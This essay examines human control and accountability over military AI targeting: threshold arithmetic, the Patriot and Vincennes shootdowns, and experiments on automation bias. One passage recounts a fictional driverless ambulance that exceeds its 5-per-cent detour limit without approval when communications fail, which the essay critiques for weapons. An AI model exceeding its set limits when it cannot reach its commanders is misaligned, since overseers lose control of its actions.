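| 1. Troops may attack declared hostile forces nominated by System A, version 4, within Area North for the next 14 days. | The force commander, for choosing the system, the area and the period |
| 2. A nomination is not positive identification. An analyst must first confirm it from a source less than 24 hours old that System A did not use. | The analyst, for the confirmation; the head of intelligence, for making such sources available |
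| 3. Staff will discard any nomination with a probability below 0.9. | The force commander, for the number; the chief tester, for evidence that the probabilities are accurate in Area North |
| 4. If the approving commander cannot examine the confirmation in the time available, she will not attack. | The approving commander, for refusing; her superiors, for supporting the refusal |
| 5. The force commander retains approval for any building that a current or past record lists as a school, hospital or place of worship. | The force commander, for each approval; the head of intelligence, for searching the records |
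| 6. Nothing in this rule limits unit self-defence. | The unit commander, for judging that a threat was imminent |

Under this rule, a strike on the false command post would face two extra obstacles. The analyst would need fresh evidence from another source, and the decision would go to the force commander because an old record listed the site as a school. If the strike went ahead and hit the school, an investigator would know whom to ask about each failure. The rule would also let some real targets escape, particularly moving ones. The force commander would have accepted that risk by signing the rule, and the lieutenant colonel would not have to defend it every time she said no.

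### The alert threshold

No test can show that 0.9 is the right number for Clause 3. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, illustrates the difficulty with an example. Intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and troops see one that may hold explosives or harmless cargo. Troops who fire more readily will stop more real threats but also kill more innocent drivers. Santoro argues that doctrine and rules of engagement should set this balance in advance, because operators under pressure will not set it consistently.

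Simple arithmetic turns such a balance into a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the van is a real threat, C_wrong the cost of attacking an innocent van and C_miss the cost of letting a dangerous one go. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_wrong, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Attacking is therefore the better choice when

*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

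If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold is 0.9. If it is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.8.

If 100 vans each have a 0.85 probability of being a threat, troops using the 0.9 threshold hold fire on all of them and miss about 85 threats. Under the 0.8 threshold, they attack all 100 and hit about 15 that are not threats. Both policies use the same software and evidence, and differ only in how much worse somebody thinks it is to kill the wrong people than to miss a threat. Engineers cannot settle that value judgment by testing, and whoever makes it should sign for it. If the threshold is the supplier's default setting, a software company may have made one of the most important decisions of the campaign without anyone noticing.

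The formula also depends on calibrated probabilities, meaning that about nine in ten of the vans scored 0.9 are threats. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. The score describes how well the image fits what the model learned, so in fog, or if the enemy has put out cardboard wheels, there may be no truck at all. The Cove's score of 0.94 would pass a threshold of 0.9, but if nominations with that score were right only three times in four, it should fail even the 0.8 threshold.

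One threshold can't suit every target, since a mistake about a truck on an empty road does less harm than one about a building that could hold 200 children. The formula also allows only two choices, even though staff can often wait for another drone pass. And a high score never replaces legal requirements, so a commander with a specific reason to doubt a nomination must act on that doubt whatever the score.

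### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, attacked friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because people had made these decisions badly in advance. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. Soon afterwards, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

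Air defenders normally work under one of three weapons control orders. "Weapons free" lets them fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" lets them fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. The choice of order therefore settles in advance whether they may fire on an unidentified aircraft. But the Patriot crew fired on the Tornado under the exception for self-defence, killing its crew, because Patriot's computer had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

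The computer applied fixed rules about how an object flew. A British board of inquiry found that the rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were far too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also lacked some identification codes and its normal communications with headquarters, so it had little chance of a second opinion. Its crew, who had trained to react quickly and trust the system, followed their rules and fired.

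The army then tried to give people more control. According to ARI, which draws on an account by John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied Patriot, units put their launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge, the tactical director, ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode Patriot fires at a target it has classified as a threat unless somebody stops it, so making the launchers ready was enough to start the engagement. The safeguard relied on the officer knowing this, but the officer either did not know it or forgot it.

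In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, its weak identification of friendly aircraft and the poor links between batteries and the wider air picture. It called for more operator control. The British board had also pointed to the classification rules, the rules of engagement, training and equipment. The causes they identified lay with many offices. Nobody appears to have faced trial over either shootdown, and the public findings did not name an official responsible for the overbroad classification rules. The crews had followed their training, so blaming them alone would have been unfair. But the people who had made the decisive choices were hard to identify, partly because nobody had been required to sign for those choices as decisions about whom to shoot.

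The threshold calculation helps to explain the errors. An error rate that looks excellent in a test can still produce mostly false alarms when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The task force counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the classification rules had mistaken just one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, there would have been 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so any given alarm would have had an 18 per cent chance of being real. To reach 90 per cent, the system could have raised only one false alarm in the whole campaign.

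Even so, the formula might favour firing. If a missed missile would kill ten soldiers and a mistaken shot would kill two aircrew, the threshold is 2/(2 + 10), or about 17 per cent, and an alarm with an 18 per cent chance of being real just exceeds it. Someone could defend firing at those odds, but should have to do so openly. In this case the crew had a third and better option, which was to wait. The British board thought that the Tornado's changing course would probably then have led the computer to reclassify it.

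### The case for deciding in advance

Santoro concludes from problems like this that human overrides are least reliable when the stakes are highest, because time is short and the operator often knows no more than the system does. Developers can in principle build into a model any contextual clues about the white van that are regular enough to guide a soldier, and when a situation is too new for the model, a tired soldier may do no better. Santoro would have people set the balance of risks during design and then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, rather than rely mainly on human approval of each target.

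Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" to make people accountable for such advance decisions. In it, a commander would authorise what an autonomous system may do when no human can intervene. The idea comes from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later cannot decide. The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down very fast operations and speeding up very slow ones so that a person could follow each decision. The directive would cover the system's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it suits, the missions it may carry out, the records it must keep and the commander's tolerance for risk. It would also set out the separate responsibilities of the manufacturer and the commander. Senior officers would need to understand a summary and accept ultimate responsibility.

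Devitt calls this "meaningful human command", in which somebody remains responsible for how a force uses a system without having to control it constantly. The proposal deals well with consent, because a commander who signs after receiving partial or misleading information has not made a free decision and cannot fairly carry all the blame. As Devitt admits, though, advance care directives in medicine have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter, since illness rarely follows the course that a patient imagined. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that a machine will not change its mind. This helps more with a torpedo hunting one kind of ship than with a machine used in a city, where the circumstances may still change.

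In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for a looser arrangement. They extend mission command to machines, so that a commander states the purpose and the machine chooses the method. In their fictional example, a driverless vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour. The vehicle's message does not get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the decision afterwards.

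That is probably the right result for an ambulance, but it would be a dangerous model for an attack. Approval after the event can't undo an explosion, and a weapon that relaxed its limits whenever communications failed would gain authority every time the enemy jammed its radio. It would also break the ordinary principle that subordinates may tighten rules of engagement but never exceed them. Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust behind mission command does not carry over to machines. For lethal force, the safer default is to hold fire when a machine reaches a limit and cannot contact its commanders.

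### The case for judgment at the moment

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that a human must keep the lethal decision in close ground combat. The argument begins with a mistake Ramos made as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

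The story is weak evidence that human judgment prevents errors, because an experienced leader with several sources that agreed still got it wrong. Ramos concedes that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions. The story is much better evidence about accountability, because within moments of the mistake everyone knew who had decided and could ask him why. The Patriot inquiries did not establish as much, even with years of work and large staffs.

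Ramos mainly argues that much of what appears on a wartime street can only be understood in context. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a model that compares pixels with learned patterns cannot judge intent. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean or structured airspace. This may concede too much, since the Patriot errors happened in the air.

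Much of the disagreement depends on what the person making the final decision can find out. Santoro is right about an operator who sees only the machine's score, because that operator's approval adds no information, but Ramos is right about a crew that can see a school bus at the gate when the file describes a command post. No drafter could have listed every such clue beforehand. For planned attacks, rules can combine the two positions by letting the person on the spot be stricter than the threshold but never looser. The lieutenant colonel could then refuse a nomination scored 0.97 because something looked wrong, but could not approve one scored 0.7 on a good feeling. Missile defence is harder, since refusing to intercept can lead to deaths within seconds.

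### Five seconds to decide

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require a five-second window for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond immediately would be exempt. ARI relies partly on research into drivers taking over from automated cars, and reports that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven.

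An officer deciding whether a building is a school has a harder task than a driver looking at a road. A quick reader gets through about 20 words in five seconds, which is not enough for the summary of a target file, let alone the evidence behind it. ARI also undermines the five-second figure in its own paper, where it argues that the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless when an operator has ten seconds or less, as it says happened in the Patriot shootdowns. The British board estimated that the Patriot crew had longer, about a minute, and they still fired at the Tornado. Another five seconds mattered less than better information and a reason to doubt the label.

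The exemption for urgent defensive systems would probably cover Patriot, the proposal's main example. The minimum would improve decision support very little, because somebody already approves each strike, usually more slowly than the minimum requires. The reported 20-second checks on Lavender's targets, for example, took four times the five-second minimum. A legal minimum could also become the normal allowance, and an army could answer a complaint about a rushed strike by showing that the operator had the required five seconds.

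ARI presents five seconds as a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it. The proposal's one real strength is that a force wanting to remove the human decision would need a waiver or an exemption, which somebody would have to request and justify. That benefit comes from the duty to justify, so it would survive if Congress dropped the five-second figure. For decision support, commanders could set a minimum time for each task by timing trained staff as they open the sources, check them and find planted errors. If the staff need four minutes to catch most of the errors, the rules of engagement should require four minutes, and a commander who cuts that to two should sign for the decision.

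## How people respond to machine recommendations

A test that times staff as they search for planted errors would also show how many they miss. An officer with plenty of time can still approve a wrong nomination because she trusts the software too much, or reject a correct one because she trusts it too little.

### Too much trust and too little

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion. People show automation bias when they accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and algorithm aversion when they choose their own judgment over a machine's advice although the evidence favours the machine. Both terms compare a person's trust with the machine's reliability, so an approval rate means little by itself. An officer who approves 95 nominations in 100 may be careless, or the software may be right 95 times in 100.

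Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. An officer commits an error of commission if she follows wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a school that the software has labelled a command post. She commits an error of omission if she fails to act because the software gave no warning. If a program normally flags schools but one is missing from its map, no flag appears and perhaps nobody thinks to check for one. Most experiments measure only errors of commission.

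Too little trust in a machine can be just as deadly as too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A general instruction to be sceptical of computers might have saved the Tornado in 2003, when a Patriot crew believed a wrong label and fired, but it would not have helped the airliner.

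### How many errors get through

Suppose software produces *N* nominations, of which a share *p* are correct, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. The number of wrong nominations she approves is

*N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*).

If 90 of 100 nominations are correct and a reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors, the reviewer stops three wrong nominations and lets seven through. These numbers are invented, but a force could measure the actual catch rate by planting errors among the nominations.

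The formula treats *p* and *c* as separate, although a more accurate machine can make its reviewer more likely to miss its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has checked 200 nominations without finding a mistake doesn't expect to find one in the next.

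| Nominations | Share correct | Wrong nominations | Share of errors caught | Wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| 100 | 92% | 8 | 10% | 7.2 |
| 100 | 98% | 2 | 5% | 1.9 |
| 500 | 98% | 10 | 5% | 9.5 |

At 92 per cent accuracy, the machine is slightly better than before, but the reviewer has relaxed so much that more errors get through. At 98 per cent, the machine makes so few errors that fewer get through, even though she catches almost none. But if the force uses the better machine to produce five times as many nominations, she approves 9.5 wrong ones. That is more than with the original software, so there are more mistaken strikes even though each nomination is less likely to be wrong.

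The reviewer's job also becomes very dull. If 98 per cent of nominations are correct and she catches 5 per cent of the errors, she stops an average of one error in every 1,000 nominations.

The formula also leaves out the correct nominations that a reviewer rejects. If the original reviewer rejected one in five of the 90 correct nominations, the force would lose 18 real targets to stop three false ones. That might still be the right choice if the false ones were schools, but a force that measures only *c* would not notice the lost targets.

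### Why people accept or reject advice

Checking a recommendation takes effort and agreeing usually takes one click, so people are more likely to agree when they have a heavy workload or little time. Bode notes that people defer to machines more in the high-pressure, high-stress situations typical of war. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, opacity and the limits of human attention together push the human decision-maker to the margins. An officer who can't see why the software nominated a building can't question a particular step in its reasoning, so she must accept or reject the nomination as a whole.

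When several people work on one strike, each may check less carefully because they expect the others to check. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. For example, an analyst may forward a building as a target despite doubts because a lawyer will review it, the lawyer may assume that the analyst has studied the images, and the commander may rely on both their signatures. Software can make this worse if staff assume that it has also checked the target carefully.

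Staff who appear to show automation bias are sometimes just following procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote them. In a brief comment on Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, they say that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. If so, the choice of those levels may have mattered more than the habits of individual reviewers.

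In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) criticizes legal and ethical scholars for often assuming that officers will approve AI-recommended targets without scrutiny, while overlooking evidence that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high. The experiments partly support both views.

### Aircraft, drones and random advice

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and the participant could switch. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the adviser a human analyst or an AI, how well tested they said it was, and whether its answer was right.

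People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after about 20 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The curve shows how often people switched, whether or not they were right to. Participants had identified only about 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, little better than chance, so many had good reason to want advice. The sample also included few experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

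Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. In their first experiment, 135 people played drone operators. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

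When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Those who reversed were no more confident afterwards than before, so they seem to have given in rather than been persuaded. But people were more likely to reverse when their first answer was wrong, so they were still using some judgment.

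Holbrook and colleagues intended the experiment as a test of memory under uncertainty, not a model of real targeting. Participants couldn't look at the symbol again, ask for another picture or find out whether the robot had been right earlier. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to decisions in a well-run headquarters with days to plan. It is more relevant to The Cove's commander at 0247, who also had an uncertain picture, confident advice and no way to check it.

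### What happens with military participants

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the civilians switched to the AI's answer in about 18 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. The cadets did so in about 8 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views and knowledge of AI.

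This is encouraging, but the study can't show that military training made the difference. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, identifying 77 per cent correctly in practice, against 52 per cent for civilians. The adjustment should remove some of that advantage, but probably not all. AI background did not significantly predict errors once the researchers had separated cadets from civilians, which weakens the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI.

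The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, even though the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the untested one, because the researchers had randomised accuracy separately. Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be in real life, but in the experiment the cadets were trusting a label unrelated to accuracy. An officer who reads "validated" on a supplier's screen could make the same mistake.

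The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 44 per cent of the cadets' trials. This figure probably overstates aversion, because it includes every case in which the AI was right and the cadet did not switch. The AI was right in roughly 258 of the 516 trials, and the study counts 229 of those as aversion. Since cadets usually identified the aircraft correctly on their own, in most of the 229 they had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

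In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed 54 Australian trainee officers film clips of a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried a correct AI-style label, some an incorrect one and some none. The labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 trainees, but again found no significant effect.

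That result is reassuring about wrong labels, but it also raises the worry that people will not benefit from correct ones. One clip series included an oddly shaped camera, which trainees often mistook for a rifle. In the clear version, the estimated chance of a correct decision was about 94 per cent with a rifle but 32 per cent with the camera, and correct labels did not significantly help. Better use of the labels might have stopped trainees from shooting people who were holding cameras.

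The samples were also small. In the blurred version of the same series, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with an incorrect label and 70 per cent with no label. A gap of 17 points would matter a great deal in combat, but with only 27 people tested, it could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that labels have no effect. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, so the trainees may have ignored them.

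*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest military study, comes closest to real decision support. Researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, describing what appears to be the same study, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human analysts rather than the software. The difference disappeared when participants received more detail.

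This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers always defer to computers. But an approval rate doesn't measure how many errors people catch. A reviewer might approve 60 per cent of an AI's nominations and 70 per cent of a human analyst's, and still approve most of the false ones from both. More detail improves decisions only if it helps people tell good nominations from bad ones, not if it just makes them readier to approve. Participants also knew that nobody would die and that no superior was waiting for the next target. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

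Senior American officers also describe themselves as cautious. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. Trust fell to 0.47 when a system caused the most civilian deaths.

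Officers give such answers when they have time to think, so the answers don't show how the same officers would handle the fortieth nomination of a night shift. Their trust also rose with the system's precision, from 0.59 at the lowest level to 0.70 at the highest. Trusting a more precise system more is sensible, but that added trust can also lower *c*.

These results are more consistent than they seem. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check the robot's advice against, and most gave way. The cadets and the Australian trainees could see the aircraft or the weapon, and mostly relied on what they saw. People seem to resist a machine best when they have their own evidence, which a reviewer of AI nominations often lacks. The order also matters. The cadets and Holbrook's participants answered before they heard the advice, so they had an opinion to defend, whereas a targeting officer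 normally sees the machine's answer first.

There is little evidence about how military staff check advice from language models. Most of these experiments used brief labels or suggestions, whereas a language model can supply a page of reasons and reply to objections. Holbrook's talking robot is perhaps the nearest equivalent. In a second experiment, people trusted its most humanlike version modestly more than its least humanlike one, although both gave equally worthless advice. Fluency might similarly increase trust in a targeting assistant, but this needs testing with officers who have real files to check.

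### Whether people feel responsible

An officer can be responsible under the rules without feeling responsible, and that feeling may affect how carefully she checks a machine's recommendation. Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue tested this in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Military cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a cautious one.

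The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases. Cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, but an indirect measure of agency, the sense of causing what happens, rose in the morally difficult cases. They may therefore have felt involved in the act while thinking of the decision as partly the machine's. A simulation can't show whether they would feel the same after a real strike, but the reported drop in responsibility is troubling for a system that relies on the approver to take the decision seriously. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino argue in a 2026 editorial, *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, that such systems influence moral judgment and responsibility more as they become more autonomous.

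People don't always notice when a machine's recommendation influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, participants often said they distrusted a robot's morals. Nobody reported following it blindly, and those who took its advice gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths. Those reasons may be genuine, but people can also accept a recommendation first and find a reason afterwards, and interviewers can't easily tell the two apart. An investigator who asks an officer why she approved a strike will face the same difficulty.

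### Training, experience and a second pair of eyes

Training appears to help with some errors. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants in a simulated flight task about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. Those participants followed fewer wrong instructions from the computer, but were no better at noticing problems that it failed to report. Teaching officers to notice what a system omits is much harder than teaching them to question what it shows.

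In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, want officers to train against overreliance whenever they train with AI. They draw on Aristotle's idea that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it, and argue that a commander who repeatedly defers to software will lose the ability to judge for herself. They do not measure this effect, but their argument suggests a simple precaution. Staff could regularly work through old targets without the software to check whether their judgment is getting worse.

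Experience with a tool can help people learn where it fails, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Experience can also lead them to adopt the tool's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a set of experiments from 2023, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they worked without it, and applied its bias even to ambiguous cases. If analysts learn from software that long, low buildings are barracks, they may go on mistaking schools for barracks when they work without the software.

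In theory, a second reviewer should reduce errors, but this may not happen if each reviewer relaxes because the other is there. If two people each independently catch 30 per cent of ten errors, 4.9 get through on average, compared with seven for one reviewer. If each catches only 15 per cent, 7.2 get through, slightly more than with one reviewer. In the flight study from 2000, crews of two were as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions and to miss unreported problems. A second reviewer is probably more useful if she sees the evidence before the nomination or her colleague's verdict, although that study didn't test this.

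### Whether telling people they will answer for it helps

The evidence only partly supports the idea that an officer will check more carefully if she knows she must answer for the result, though armed forces rely heavily on that idea.

In another study from 2000, *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to account for their performance on a simulated flight task. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. But a similar instruction made no significant difference when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in 1998. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had told them they would have to explain themselves.

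The results may differ because professional pilots already expect to answer for their decisions, so another reminder adds little. Officers are more like the pilots than the students in this respect. Alternatively, careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, in which case making others feel accountable would not make them careful. Neither study involved targeting or modern AI.

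In Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, the robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs, but most still deferred to it when it disagreed. They had no means of checking, so a stronger sense of responsibility could have made them more anxious but not more accurate. Warning a commander that she will answer for each strike is therefore most likely to work when she has time, evidence and a real chance to refuse, and a sterner warning can't make up for the lack of all three.

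An officer who has to answer only for her rejections would probably approve more recommendations. She has a better reason to examine them closely if she must explain how she checked a sample of her decisions, including approvals that turned out well.

### What a force can fairly demand

Suppose a force tests its trained reviewers by planting errors and finds that, working at normal speed, they miss seven in ten. The lieutenant colonel then misses a real error, and the strike hits the school. She controlled the approval, but she didn't know about the error, and the force had already found that trained reviewers miss most errors of this kind. It would be unfair to punish her as though she had been unusually careless, unless something in front of her, such as a photograph of a playground, should have made a competent officer stop.

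An error can deserve blame even if it is common. Drivers who hit a cyclist while looking at their phones are not excused because many other drivers look at theirs. But automation bias is harder to avoid than looking at a phone, because an officer can't simply decide to be free of it, and the experiments suggest that trying harder helps only somewhat. It is reasonable to blame her for the parts of the task she controls. She can open the sources she has time to open, record which ones she relied on, say when she could not check, and refuse if the rules require it. If she skipped all of that to finish early, she can't reasonably excuse herself by saying that her colleagues also miss errors.

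The force can't fairly demand that an officer catch every mistake the machine makes. *Who is controlling whom?*, a 2023 study of AI in security decisions, warns that people who keep the power to decide may become "moral scapegoats" for the machine's mistakes. It suggests that this could be a moral harm that comes with better decisions overall. If so, that is unfair to the officer, who takes the blame for errors that everybody expected to remain while the force gets the faster and perhaps more accurate system.

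A reviewer's superiors have much less excuse than she does, because they can see the pattern of errors, while she sees one nomination at a time. If a headquarters handles 1,000 nominations a day, a tenth of them are wrong and its reviewers catch 30 per cent of the errors, it will approve about 70 false targets a day. Whoever sets that pace after seeing the test results has accepted those 70 errors and should answer for them. A commander who never asked for a test can't plead ignorance, because psychologists have published evidence of automation bias since the 1990s.

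## Interface design: what the operator can see, question and refuse

A commander who learns from tests that reviewers miss most errors can give them more time or training, or change the screen they work on. The screen's designer decides which facts appear when a target nomination opens, which take three clicks to find, and which button is already highlighted. If a designer puts the date of a satellite photograph on the third page of a target file, and reviewers usually have time for one page, most of them will approve strikes without knowing how old the photograph is. The reviewer is accountable for each approval, even though the designer partly determined it by choosing where to put the date.

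### Moral buffers

The engineer Mary Cummings uses "moral buffer" to mean something, such as an interface, that lets people distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. The term appears in the 2004 article *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*, and *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) applies it to software that advises people.

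A buffer can work through distance. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. About 70 per cent refused when the victim was close by, but only 35 per cent when he was out of sight. A buffer can also work by making the computer seem to be in charge. Cummings's example is APACHE, a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but doctors who have often seen it be right may start following it by habit and feel that the computer decided to end life support.

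Milgram's participants were obeying a man in the room rather than reading a screen, and APACHE is only an example of what could happen. Screens can also bring people closer to the consequences. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) mention in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that drone pilots often suffer emotionally from killing people at long range.

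The effect probably depends on what the screen shows. Hew (2017), in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, distinguishes sensors that extend human senses, such as video cameras, from sensors such as radar, which infer that an object exists and display it as a symbol. A pilot watching video may see a man carrying a child, whereas an officer looking at a map may see only a red diamond. Cummings also criticises a military planning program for using a cheerful cartoon dog as its help function. The dog is in poor taste, but it seems much less likely to affect a decision than a display that reduces a building full of people to a number and a diamond.

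### Levels of automation, consent and veto

Engineers use the term "level of automation" for how much of a task a machine takes over. One widely used scale has ten levels. At level 1, the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists every option, at level 3 it narrows the list to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and may report afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores people altogether.

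*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) uses five levels to describe how the human role changes. At the first level people decide directly, at the third they supervise, and at the fifth they only set limits before the system acts. A tool can have different levels for different parts of a task. For example, software may find and rank buildings with almost no human involvement but still need human approval for each strike.

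The difference between the fifth and sixth levels matters most when people are busy. Suppose software produces 100 nominations an hour, ten of them wrong, and an officer has time to examine 30. For simplicity, assume those 30 include three of the wrong ones and she catches all three. At the fifth level, strikes need her consent, so 27 correct ones go ahead and the 70 nominations she never opened wait. At the sixth, strikes go ahead unless she vetoes them, so all 90 correct ones happen, along with seven wrong ones that no one has examined.

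A veto can be the right choice against incoming missiles, but it is very hard to justify for buildings, which will still be there tomorrow. Whoever chooses the veto should answer for the seven wrong strikes, since the officer could not have examined those nominations. Designers can also turn consent into a veto without changing the official procedure. An "approve all" button, or a list with every box already ticked, lets the officer approve the 70 unopened nominations with one click.

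Cummings argues against high levels of automation where conditions change quickly, because no program can allow for every situation and because people who only monitor lose track of what is happening. Lower levels of automation keep people involved but give them more work.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced naval air defence system in the world. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is unusually informative because investigators could compare the crew's recollections with the ship's data tapes.

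The aircraft was in the air for only seven minutes. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, one of its guns had jammed, and it was turning so hard that books and equipment fell off the desks. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, adds that the ship had entered Iranian waters against standing orders. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport, and intelligence had warned of trouble around the July 4 holiday. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, partly because it was 27 minutes late and the ship and the airport were in different time zones.

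| | What the system recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Mode III only, which civilian aircraft use and military ones can use too | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
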